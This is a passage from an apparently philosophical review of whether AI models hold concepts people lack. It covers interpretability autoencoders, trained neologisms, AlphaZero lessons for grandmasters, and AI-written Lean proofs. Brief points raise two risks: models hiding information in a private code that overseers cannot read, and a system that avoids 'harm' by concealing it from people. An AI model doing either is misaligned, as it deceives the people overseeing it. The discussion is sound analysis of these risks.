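A model can also use a familiar category without being ready to name it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. When they asked what part of speech would come next, the word appeared as the model read the same passage. The model must have been sensitive to the category both times. Native speakers similarly follow rules of grammar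 that they cannot state but linguists can. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that when researchers stopped the model from using its J-space, it lost more complex abilities but could still speak fluently, use correct grammar and recall simple facts. Much of the activity outside the J-space therefore seems to serve tasks that people understand.

The lens cannot find an unshared category directly, because its results always consist of words. A network with a feature for trell might be more likely to produce "illness" or "death" when the feature was active. The lens would then list those words, and a reader would think of a familiar concept. The basic version of the lens can also miss an ordinary concept that takes several words to express, because it has only one direction for each item in the model's vocabulary.

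### What survives translation into text

A *natural language autoencoder* can use whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two modified copies of the model they wanted to study. The first copy, the *verbaliser*, receives the activity of one layer and writes a description. The second, the *reconstructor*, sees only the description and tries to produce the original activity. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction accurate. The measure of success is

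*1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of the activity from its mean)*,

which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activity, and 1 if it is perfect.

The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the text the model had been reading, which gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. The main training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. So a page of readable English can capture most of the variation in a layer's activity, at least when a copy of the model reads it.

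The remaining 20 to 40 per cent might include content that no English text can express, but it could also be missing for more ordinary reasons. The description may leave out details that would take too long to write down, or the reconstructor may decode it incorrectly. The score was also still rising slowly with more training, so the size of the remainder depends partly on how long the researchers trained the copies. A higher score also doesn't always mean a more informative description. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower than those for two smaller models but did best on four of the five tests of whether the descriptions contained information that should be in the activity.

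The two copies could also have developed a private code for the recovered part instead of using English, because the reward doesn't require the text to be readable or meaningful to people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes reduced the score only slightly, whereas they would have reduced it much more if the code depended on exact wording.

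However, the descriptions are not reliable in detail. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Such false claims were common, although claims about the general theme were more often true. Deleting a single true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a single false one, but false claims on the right subject helped more than irrelevant ones. A description can therefore work partly by suggesting the right subject to the reconstructor, even if what it says about that subject is false.

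This matters for unshared categories because the reconstructor began as a copy of the model and probably has the same categories. Suppose the activity contains the feature for deceptive promises, deceptive cadences and late branches in computer programs. The verbaliser has no word for this category, so it lists a few examples. The examples activate the same category in the reconstructor, which reproduces the activity exactly. A person who reads the list thinks of an overturned expectation and misses the more exact category. Paraphrasing or translating the list would not help, since it would still contain the examples. So even a perfect score would not prove that people share all of the model's categories.

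A better test would replace the reconstructor with people, who would read the descriptions and try to predict which new inputs would produce the same activity. If they did as well as the model's copy, they would have learned the category from the English descriptions. If they did much worse, the category would be a promising candidate for further study. Researchers could also look for parts of the activity that several autoencoders all fail to recover, and check whether altering these parts changes what the model does.

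### The conjecture that few important concepts are untranslatable

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that neural networks have few or no concepts that are both vital to their behaviour and beyond human understanding. They call this the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. They allow that a machine may have concepts people lack at present, since good explanations might make these understandable. They use the term *alien concepts* for those that no explanation could make understandable to people. The strong version of the conjecture is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, and the weak version is that they can understand most of it.

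They do not argue that the principle is true, and leave it to others to prove or refute. They say it should be taken seriously because interpretability research depends on it. Researchers could not explain a network to people who were unable to understand most of its important concepts. This gives researchers a reason to hope that the principle is true, or to work as if it were, but the field could still be based on a false assumption.

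The principle draws on an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory, and perhaps any mind above some threshold can likewise understand whatever any other such mind understands. The analogy is weakest at the step from imitation to understanding. With enough time and paper, a person could do all of SmartCredit's calculations by hand and get the same output for every customer. That person would be imitating the network perfectly but might still have no idea what the customers with high values in a middle unit had in common.

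It is also hard to say what would refute the principle, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi have not yet defined the class of systems or how much behaviour counts as "most". For the weak version, they suggest using the share of variation that an explanation accounts for as a measure. The scores of natural language autoencoders on this measure all exceed one half, which seems to favour the principle, but they show what a copy of the model can recover from a description, while the principle is about people.

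A single case could refute the strong version. Researchers would first have to identify a category repeatedly and by more than one method. They would then have to show that it was important, for instance by showing that the network did much worse without it, and worse than when they removed other parts of its activity of the same size. Finally, they would have to try to teach the category to people, giving them the best available descriptions, thousands of examples, corrections and any tools they wanted, and then test them on new cases without showing them the network's answers. If people kept failing but could learn equally complicated categories that other people had devised, and if a second machine learned the category easily from the same examples, it would be reasonable to conclude that the obstacle lay in human understanding. To refute the weak version, researchers would have to show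 that categories like this were responsible for most of the network's important behaviour.

A defender of the principle could always answer that the learners needed more time or a better explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave room for this answer, because the strong version of the principle allows people as much time as they need, along with memory aids and other tools. Repeated failures to teach a category could therefore make the principle steadily less plausible but never disprove it. One successful course of lessons would be enough to show that a particular category was not alien.

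## Whether people can learn, name or borrow a machine's categories

People may have to deal with a machine's category before anyone has had time to learn it. English speakers face a mild version of this problem with the Dutch word *gezelligheid*, which means a warm, sociable cosiness. They can use "cosiness" as an approximation, or spend enough time with Dutch speakers to use the Dutch word properly. Cappelen and Dever describe two similar options for machine contents that people cannot translate. *Bridging* means finding a human content that corresponds to the machine's in some useful way, and *integration* means acquiring the machine's content.

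### Finding a human content that is close enough

The simplest way to relate a machine's category to a human one is by similarity. The logician Gottlob Frege thought that two speakers were unlikely to attach exactly the same sense to a name, but that they could communicate if their senses were similar. The epidemiologists in the lifespan example might likewise treat trell as a kind of infection. They would be wrong about some cases, but perhaps not many.

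The content of a machine's category can also partly overlap with what people understand. Someone who describes a painting over the telephone conveys only part of what it represents. Similarly, if a case of trell is by its nature a danger to life, people who understand only that much have grasped part of the machine's content. The machine's content might also be poorer than people's, with coarser versions of the distinctions they draw.

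If people can find neither a similar content nor a shared part, Cappelen and Dever suggest looking for a human content with the same role. They take their example from philosophers who disagree about what content is. "Ouch" expresses pain, while "I am in pain" reports it, so they do not say the same thing. But a listener who treats "Ouch" as if it meant "I am in pain" will still know to fetch a doctor. Hospital staff use a diagnosis to decide whom to treat and how. If the system's flag also helps them do this well, they can use it as a diagnosis even if no diagnosis they know has the same content.

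Cappelen and Dever call the result *communication\**, because it resembles communication without requiring the same content on both sides. How good a bridge is depends on what people want to do with it. Suppose "infection" fits 95 of every 100 cases the system flags. That is close enough to plan how many hospital beds to buy, but not to choose a treatment if the usual drugs for infection would kill the other five patients.

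### Two ways of borrowing a word

Adding a machine's category to human language looks easy at first. If the system flashes a red light whenever it finds a certain feature, people can introduce a word for things with that feature. Cappelen and Dever use the word "gloobish" for this and distinguish two possible meanings.

With *semantic deference*, "gloobish" means "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes", so the system is part of the word's meaning. With *metasemantic deference*, "gloobish" simply means P, the property that the system in fact picks out, and people's reliance on the system only explains how the word came to mean that. If nobody had ever built the system, nothing would have been gloobish on the first reading, because there would have been no feature that the system picked out. On the second reading, the same things would have been gloobish as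 now.

Semantic deference is easy, since anyone can stipulate a definition, but it achieves little. Cappelen and Dever define "iliadic" as whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek. People who know no Greek can then use the word, but they learn nothing about the poem by doing so, and could do as much by quoting the Greek.

Metasemantic deference would bring the machine's content into the language, but people may not be able to achieve it. Cappelen and Dever give two reasons for doubt. First, deferring to someone may involve respecting them as knowing more about the subject, as Putnam did when he relied on botanists to tell elms from beeches, and a machine may not know anything. Second, even if deference can pass meanings between people, it may not pass them from a machine to people.

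The first of these worries may not be serious. Wilhelm Röntgen named X-rays in 1895 after he saw a screen glow near his apparatus, without having to believe that the screen knew anything. But he named the rays by their effect, as people named heat, instead of deferring to the screen. Someone who names a feature by its effect on a red light faces the *qua* problem again, since several features may be present whenever the light flashes. Deferring to the machine's own content was supposed to avoid this problem, but a word borrowed from the unit in the hospital example would be no more definite than the unit's content.

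The other requirements for integration depend on what gives the machine's outputs their content. If it is causal interaction with other users, as externalists might say, people may only have to interact with the system in the right way for a while. If it is a convention of truthfulness and trust, as in Lewis's account of language, people may be unable to join in, because a machine may be unable to take part in conventions.

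### Inventing words for use with machines

Researchers have begun to invent words for concepts that people and machines do not share. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines divide up the world differently and need neologisms to communicate. Some of these new words would stand for human concepts that machines lack, and others for machine concepts that people lack.

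They think that a useful word has to be general enough to use often and specific enough to be informative. "Doomscroll" is both, but people would hardly ever need a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table. A new word can also combine with old ones, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse", and it can prevent a common mistake. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a unit whose activity matched human judgments of sentiment fairly well. The familiar name encourages people to assume that the unit tracks what they mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that it probably differs in ways they have yet to discover.

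Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe any new concept by combining existing words, but reply that the description might be very long, and that nobody wants to define a house each time they mention one. This is a good argument that new words would be convenient. But if every machine concept has a description in ordinary language, none is unshared, and the new words would only be abbreviations. If a concept has no such description, a new word would label it without explaining it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a related point about compression, that a zip file is shorter than the original file but not generally easier to understand.

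The proposed method, *neologism embedding learning*, is simple. The researchers add a new word to a language model's vocabulary, with its own list of numbers (its *embedding*), and put it into ordinary prompts. For each prompt they have one response that they want and one that they don't. They then adjust the new embedding, and nothing else in the model, until the model favours the wanted responses. In symbols, they choose the embedding *E* that minimises the average of

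*L(x, y₁, y₂)*,

where *x* is a prompt containing the new word, *y₁* is the wanted response and *y₂* the unwanted one. *L* gets smaller as the model comes to favour *y₁* over *y₂*. Since the rest of the model stays fixed, it behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

In one experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Google's model Gemma for answers of a given length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. None of its answers to the test questions met the requirement. They then replaced "ensure" in the request with a new word that they had trained on answers of the right length, and many more answers met the requirement.

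In another experiment, they trained a new word for variety and tested it with a game in which Gemma had to find a number from 1 to 9 by guessing repeatedly. Random guessing succeeds within 10 guesses 69 per cent of the time, and within 40 guesses over 99 per cent of the time. Gemma mostly guessed 5 and 7, so even after 100 guesses its chance of success was only about 20 per cent. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more and its chance of success rose sharply.

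People already have the concepts of length and variety, so these experiments show that people can give a machine a word for a human concept, but not that they can learn a machine's concept. A third experiment comes closer to showing that. Gemma wrote and scored several answers to each question, and the researchers trained a word on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, the average score was 3.8 out of 5. When they asked for answers that were "extremely not" good, many of which would be refusals to help, it was 3.2.

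People can use the word to ask for answers that Gemma scores highly even if they cannot say what those answers have in common. In this respect, using the word is like semantic deference to the red light. But people can also use the word to produce as many samples as they like, on any subject, and they need samples to learn the category or to name it in Kripke's way. The difference between 3.8 and 3.2 is small, though, partly because Gemma gave most answers a 4, so the word may convey only a rough version of whatever standard the model applies.

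### Asking a model what its new word means

A machine's word would be easier to learn if the machine could explain it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small version of Gemma in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained new words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, refusal, one-sentence answers and deliberately wrong answers, with 2,100 examples for each. On new questions, the words closed an average of 92 per cent of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the behaviour in the training examples.

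Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model what the words meant. For the word trained on wrong answers, it wrote that such answers lacked completeness, coherence or meaning. This is surprising, because the training had included only examples, with no description of what they had in common. But a model can make up a plausible description, so the researchers put the description into the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the model behaved the same way. They call this *plug-in evaluation*.

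Long descriptions closed 83 per cent of the gap on average, nearly as much as the words themselves. A stronger model, Gemini, produced these descriptions by summarising Gemma's answers to a questionnaire about each word. Its summaries may sometimes have drawn on the style of Gemma's answers instead of their content. The researchers suspect this happened with a word that made Gemma use "like" very often, because Gemma's answers may also have been full of "like".

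A description can also pass the test without being a good definition. The one for wrong answers closed 127 per cent of the gap, so it made the answers even worse than the training examples. It included instructions to reply with a random word or a string of characters. Following them would produce wrong answers, but nobody could learn what "wrong" means from this description.

Single-word explanations worked less well. The first synonym that the model offered closed 25 per cent of the gap on average, and the best one 39 per cent. Some synonyms looked odd to people but still worked, and Hewitt and colleagues call these *machine-only synonyms*. In an informal experiment with a word for one-sentence answers, Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its average answer length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median for a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash,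 also fell, from 37 sentences to 4.

Some of the odd synonyms may reflect where the new word's embedding started as well as what it became in training. Training has to start from the embedding of an existing word, and for the flattery word the researchers started from "single". The synonyms that Gemma then gave included "unique", "unmatched" and "unrivaled", which are much closer to "single" than to "flattering". The starting word does not explain why "lack" also worked on another model.

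Even so, "lack" is only the model's strange word for brevity, an ordinary concept, so it is not an example of an unshared category. It does show that judging explanations by how they sound is risky, because a researcher who rejected every synonym that sounded wrong would have thrown out one that worked. Accepting whatever works is also risky. The reader in a plug-in test is a model, as with natural language autoencoders, so a description can pass without any person understanding it.

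The most machine-like concept in the study was an answer to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. People can define this concept, but probably could not recognise it by reading the answers. Gemma's answers met the condition 67 per cent of the time when the prompt contained a trained word for it, and 28 per cent of the time when the prompt contained five examples instead. Gemma had thus partly learned Gemini's standard from examples. Hewitt and colleagues did not test whether people could do the same.

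### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess offers a better test with people, because expert players are used to learning from examples. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without seeing human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that AlphaZero had still developed many representations that correspond closely to human chess concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues then looked for concepts that human players lack, and reported the work in a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), and later in a journal article, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

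AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers began with positions in which two versions of the program, one clearly stronger than the other, chose different moves. In each position the search produces a best line of play and several worse ones. The researchers assumed that some concept explains why the best line was chosen, for example that it makes the pieces more active. They then looked for a direction in the network's activity, involving as few units as possible, that scores higher at each step of the best line than in the worse lines. This method requires no human labels, unlike the probes that Lomasov and colleagues used on another chess network.

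Most of the resulting directions were of no use, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They first tested whether another machine could learn the concept each direction represented. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned much less about the concept. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the directions.

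The other filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activity for 17,184 positions from human games and as many from AlphaZero's. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the activity for AlphaZero's games than from the activity for human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates. After both filters, fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates remained.

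The preprint names the four grandmasters who took part as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried four new puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's move.

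All four players' scores rose after the lessons, from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lessons and 24 of 51 afterwards. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2.

These are small numbers, and Schut and colleagues describe the study only as a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error seems too low, since the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for 13 results that vary this much. The average gain would still be more than twice this larger standard error. But with only four puzzles per concept at each stage, a player could easily get an easier set the second time.

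The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other positions, although the researchers had made this comparison for the student network. The comparison matters at least as much for people, because someone who has just seen a dozen strange but excellent moves will probably look harder for strange moves in the next dozen puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who look for such moves all the time.

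### Whether the players gained a concept or only better moves

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, which provoked Black to attack it with a pawn, and then moved it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king, so White can later give up the queen and still have the better position. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare to push a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster called this plan "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for the concept and two of the next four.

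It is hard to say what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, but they warn that their description may not capture it fully. They also say that its elements are familiar and only their combination is new. If so, the concept may combine human ones in a way that people had not thought of but already had the means to express. The novelty filter cannot exclude this, because players could still be able to build a concept from ones they already have even if it is absent from human games.

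Correct moves are also poor evidence that a player has the concept. In one case from the preprint, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle but missed an important part of the plan behind it, then rejected AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle for the same concept. But Schut and colleagues say that in the final stage the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, so they may have understood the idea without trusting it.

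Researchers could test for the concept itself by asking players to sort positions instead of solving them. Players who had studied examples of one concept would say which new positions belonged with them, and the researchers would compare their answers with the network's. Some of the positions should look suitable for a surprising plan but have an ordinary best move, to catch players who had only learned to expect surprises. A second group should study a different concept and sort the same positions. If only the first group sorted as the network does, its members would have learned the category, even if none of them could define it, and they would probably soon name it.

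The study gives some evidence that people can learn from a machine's concepts, including concepts that nobody had labelled in advance. It gives little evidence about whether people could learn most of a machine's categories, because the researchers first removed every concept that did not seem teachable to another machine. The grandmasters were also among the best players in the world, chosen because they were more likely to grasp new chess concepts. The epidemiologists looking for trell may have no comparable experts to call on.

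### What failure would cost

Cappelen and Dever give two cases in which it would matter if people could neither bridge nor integrate. In one, a system is given Asimov's rule against injuring people but lacks the concept of injury. They conclude that nobody can even think about aligning a system's goals with human ones before settling whether its contents are alien. This seems too strong, because Hewitt and colleagues got longer answers from Gemma without first finding out how it represented length. Engineers could try to teach a system a word for harm in the same way, and test it on new cases.

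Harm is a harder case because a few errors could be disastrous. Suppose the training examples are all wounds, burns and poisonings, and the system learns a category that covers sudden injuries but not the slow damage done by a polluted well. A rule about harm might work perfectly until someone used the system to choose a site for a factory. Nobody would find the error by reading the rule, because the rule would still contain the word "harm".

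A designer could instead tell the system to avoid whatever people call harm. This is semantic deference, but with the machine deferring to people, and the system would need only a concept of what people say. But it could obey the rule equally well by preventing harm or by keeping people from finding out about it.

The other case is explaining a decision to the person it affects. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of certain automated decisions. Suppose the bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because of a category that nobody there understands. It could truthfully tell her that she is gloobish, in the sense that its system flagged her, but she already knew that. Or it could approximate the category in familiar terms and say that the system tends to flag people who have recently moved house. She might then stay at the same address for two years,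 apply again and be refused again, because moving house was only the closest description the bank could find.

The bank could do better by testing changes to her records one at a time and telling her which ones would have raised her score enough. She could then check whether those records were accurate. But she would still not know why those facts should count against her, so she could not argue that they shouldn't.

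## New vocabulary in science and mathematics produced by AI

Scientists coined the words "oxygen", "gene" and "entropy" because they had no other way to say what they had found. AI systems now take part in research, and their results can be hard for people to understand for different reasons. A system may propose a hypothesis that nobody would have thought of, in words that every specialist knows. It may predict how something moves, or sort patients into groups, using a variable or class that has no name. It may write a proof full of exactly defined terms that hardly anyone understands.

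### Unlikely ideas in familiar words

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, use "alien" for research ideas that make sense but that no existing group of researchers is likely to propose. They collected 16,068 papers on language models and had a language model reduce each one to short statements about its methods. They grouped statements that expressed the same idea into a vocabulary of 273 "idea atoms". The average paper combines between three and four atoms.

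Two further models score combinations of atoms. One learns from real papers which atoms tend to appear together, and its score measures *coherence*. The other compares a combination with the past work of 39,791 authors. It takes the median score among the closest of them, so that one unusually versatile author cannot make an idea count as available to the whole field. After putting both scores on a common scale, the researchers rank each combination by

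*(1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability*,

where a larger β favours stranger ideas. With β at 0.7, they ranked all 3,353,896 possible sets of three atoms and kept the top 300, which a language model wrote up as proposals.

To test the method, the researchers rebuilt it using only papers from before 2025 and checked which combinations appeared in papers from 2025. By selecting less than 1 per cent of the candidates, they recovered the 2025 combinations at about 36 times the rate expected by chance. The method was much weaker on strictly new combinations, which best deserve the name "alien". For these, giving weight to unavailability raised the rate to only 3.24 times chance.

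These ideas raise no new problem about content. Every atom comes from papers that people can read and has a description in English, so the meaning of a proposal that combines three atoms depends only on those atoms and how they are arranged. A reader may doubt that the idea would work, or may first have to learn about an unfamiliar method, but can in principle understand the proposal by combining its parts, just as people understand what a mermaid is by combining the ideas of a woman and a fish.

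The method also cannot go beyond what its atoms can express. In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) argue that current AI systems generally have this limit, which they call the *vocabulary gap*. The systems recombine concepts from their training data but rarely invent a concept and reuse it. Cao and Yang imagine a model that has never learned any mathematics and sees five apples, seven chairs and three people. They say that no current system forms the concept of number from such examples and uses it again. They consider programs such as DreamCoder, which adds reusable pieces of code to its own library, only a partial exception because such programs are limited to narrow tasks with a ready-made test of success.

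### Variables learned from video

A network can produce variables that nobody gave it. Suppose engineers want to predict a pendulum's motion from film alone. They feed a network two successive frames, because a single frame shows the pendulum's position but not its speed. One part of the network compresses the frames into a short list of numbers, and another part predicts the next frames from that list. Because the list is short, training tends to produce numbers that help with the prediction. These numbers serve as *state variables*, quantities whose present values determine what the system will do next.

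In 2022 Boyuan Chen, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University applied this approach to a double pendulum, which has a second arm hanging from the end of the first. Physicists describe its state with four numbers, the angle and rotation speed of each arm. The program estimated that it needed about 4.7 variables, which is reasonably close to four. Of four variables it learned, two seemed to correspond loosely to the angles of the arms. The researchers could not match the other two with any speed, energy or combination of known quantities that they tried. The program also found variables for films of a lava lamp and a fire, but there was no standard list to compare these with.

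The two unmatched variables may look like concepts that people lack, but they could be ordinary physics in disguise. A single pendulum that makes small swings shows how. Call its angle θ and the speed at which the angle changes ω. With a suitable unit of time, the motion obeys

*θ′ = ω and ω′ = −θ*,

where the dash means "rate of change of". Now take the sum and the difference, *u = θ + ω* and *v = θ − ω*. Anyone who knows *u* and *v* can recover the angle as *(u + v)/2* and the speed as *(u − v)/2*, so the new pair predicts the motion just as well. Its equations are no more complicated either:

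*v′ = u and u′ = −v*.

Training a network only to predict does not favor the angle and the speed over *u* and *v*, or over countless other pairs that carry the same information. The network may have learned which states the pendulum can be in and which state follows which, but the numbers it uses to label those states are partly accidental, much as a mapmaker could draw the grid on a street plan at any angle.

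Later methods narrow the choice of variables. In 2025, researchers at Duke University published a method that looks for variables that obey linear equations, in which each rate of change is a sum of fixed multiples of the variables. Such equations make a system's long-term behaviour easier to analyse. But *u* and *v* obey linear equations whenever θ and ω do, so this requirement does not favour either pair.

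If the double pendulum's unmatched variables depend only on the familiar angles and speeds, people can in principle write each of them as a formula in those quantities. Each would then be a compound of human concepts and would not count as unshared. The researchers' failure to find such formulas is weak evidence that there are none.

### Defining a variable by its role

In 1970, David Lewis built on an idea of Frank Ramsey's to describe how a theory can define its own new terms. He compared a theory to a detective's account of a murder by three conspirators, whom the detective calls X, Y and Z. The listeners have never heard these letters used as names, but they understand them because X is whoever did what the detective says X did.

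To apply the method, one writes the whole theory as a single sentence *T(t)*, in which *t* is the new term and all the other words are already understood. Replacing *t* with a variable gives the *Ramsey sentence*, "There is something *x* such that *T(x)*". Lewis then defines the term:

*t = the one and only x such that T(x)*.

Suppose the epidemiologists in the lifespan example eventually develop a theory that trell passes from birds to people, spreads in high pressure and damages the heart. They can then define trell as the thing that does all this. They would have less trouble with the *qua* problem, because they could use the theory to work out which features of the samples matter. The definition works only if they can describe trell's role in words they already understand, and if exactly one thing plays that role, at least approximately.

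A bare predictor does not supply such a role. The pendulum's equations give the Ramsey sentence "There are an *x* and a *y* such that *x′ = y* and *y′ = −x*". The angle and the speed satisfy it, but so do *v* and *u*, in that order, so the sentence defines neither pair. Physicists can tell the pairs apart because they know that they can measure an angle with a protractor or read it off a single frame, whereas *v* also depends on the speed. The network's equations do not contain this information.

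Researchers could add the network to the theory by defining *x* and *y* as the numbers that its weights produce from the film. Exactly one pair of variables would then fit. But this would define them as "whatever this network computes", which is semantic deference, and would teach people nothing about pendulums. To make the definition more informative, researchers would have to connect the variables with something besides the network, for instance by showing that they also predict what happens when someone pushes the pendulum or changes its length.

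Aguilar and Aguirre (2025), in *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?*, make the broader complaint that machine learning in science solves problems people have already defined, and so leaves out the work of forming concepts. Like Lewis, they characterise a new concept by the constraints it has to satisfy. They express these constraints in a formal system and use it to reconstruct, partly by computer, the reasoning that led Einstein to the relativity of time. Because they already knew the outcome of that discovery, the reconstruction doesn't show that a machine could find a new concept in this way.

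### Patients in group δ

In medicine, researchers have named and tested classes that an algorithm found. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors had long suspected that the word covers several conditions. In 2019 Christopher Seymour and colleagues applied a clustering algorithm, which groups similar records without labels, to 29 routine measurements for each of 20,189 patients with sepsis in Pennsylvania hospitals. The algorithm produced four groups, which the researchers called α, β, γ and δ.

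Group δ was the smallest, with 13 per cent of the patients. Its patients had more liver trouble and septic shock than the others, and about 40 per cent of them died within 28 days, compared with 5 per cent in group α. The researchers found similar groups among 43,086 patients from later years. The groups also differed in blood markers of the body's response to infection. In simulations of an earlier clinical trial, changing the proportions of the four groups could change the result from about a one-in-three chance that the treatment helped to a more than 60 per cent chance that it did harm.

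The Greek letters were a sensible choice, since a name like "liver sepsis" would have suggested a cause that nobody had established. But δ is a category that people share, because the clustering gives an explicit rule for assigning a new patient to a group, and the rule uses only measurements that doctors already use.

It is uncertain whether "δ" names a real kind of illness. This type of algorithm can divide patients into groups even if they vary continuously, without natural divisions. If most δ patients turned out to share an underlying disorder, doctors might start using "δ" for that disorder and exclude patients who met the rule but lacked the disorder, just as people do not count fool's gold as gold. The blood markers are some evidence for a shared disorder, but not enough to identify one.

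### Kuhn's planets

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that a scientific revolution can change the meanings of scientists' words. He called theories on either side of such a change *incommensurable*, a mathematical term for lengths that have no common measure. Before Copernicus, astronomers counted the sun and the moon as planets but not the earth. Afterwards they counted the earth as a planet but not the sun. No word in the new astronomy covers exactly the things that the old word "planet" covered. Kuhn later argued that one cannot simply add the old word to the new vocabulary, because the old and new categories share some members, but neither contains the other.

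Davidson objected that Kuhn manages to explain the old theories in modern English. Kuhn replied that a historian who does this is teaching readers an old vocabulary, and that learning a language is different from translating it. Cappelen and Dever draw a similar distinction between integration and bridging. If Kuhn is right, people have often acquired concepts that their existing words could not translate, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn a machine's categories. But students of the new astronomy had textbooks, worked examples and teachers who already used the new concept, none of which come with a learned variable.

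The learned variables and classes described so far are less disruptive than the change in "planet". A formula converts *u* and *v* into the angle and speed without loss, and group δ subdivides sepsis without cutting across other diseases. Trell would be more like Kuhn's cases, since it would group some patients with some birds and some weather. No AI system is known to have caused such a change. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, calls AI's capacity for such shifts unproven. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* warns that AI could compress conceptual revolutions that used to take generations into years or months, and that people would struggle to keep up.

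### Terms that a computer can check

Mathematicians have the reverse problem. The AI-produced proofs of autumn 2026 contain terms with exact meanings that few people follow. Many of the proofs come with code in Lean, a language in which people or machines write mathematics that a computer can check. According to the Indian Express, proof assistants of this kind treat a mathematical claim as a type of object in computing and a proof of the claim as a program. If the program compiles, every step follows from the definitions and axioms.

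Anyone who introduces a new term in Lean has to define it using terms that Lean already has. For example, a whole number *n* is even if there is a whole number *k* such that *n = k + k*. A machine may add thousands of terms, each resting on earlier ones, but a reader could in principle replace every term with its definition until only the basic notions remained. The definition also determines what the term applies to in cases that nobody has considered, so the disjunction problem that arose for the unit in the hospital network does not arise here. Philosophers can still ask what the basic notions refer to, but they can ask the same about mathematics that people write.

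A term defined in Lean cannot stand for an unshared category, because its definition is built from concepts that people have. That definition may still be far too long for anyone to keep in mind. Even someone who can unfold a short definition may not understand the concept in the way a mathematician wants to. That understanding includes knowing typical examples, seeing why a slightly different definition would be less useful, and having some idea of what the concept is for.

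### When the code and the paper differ

The best-known of these proofs concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite at some point in a finite time. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) that an internal system had proved that this can happen, and released a written proof with Lean code. The proof covers a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*.

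NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that the company set 10,000 AI agents to work on the problem for 88 hours. The mathematicians it interviewed believed the result was correct, mainly because the Lean code compiled. But they had learned very little from the 166-page paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano complained that the paper does not explain which parts are important, which are routine or how the ideas feed into one another.

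Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, then found that the code and the paper do not contain the same proof. They first show how this can happen with a small example. They gave a chatbot a faulty argument that *x³ − x² − x + 1* is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as *(x − 1)(x + 1)²* instead of *(x − 1)²(x + 1)*. When they asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors and returned a valid proof. The code compiled, which confirmed the theorem but gave no evidence that the original argument was valid.

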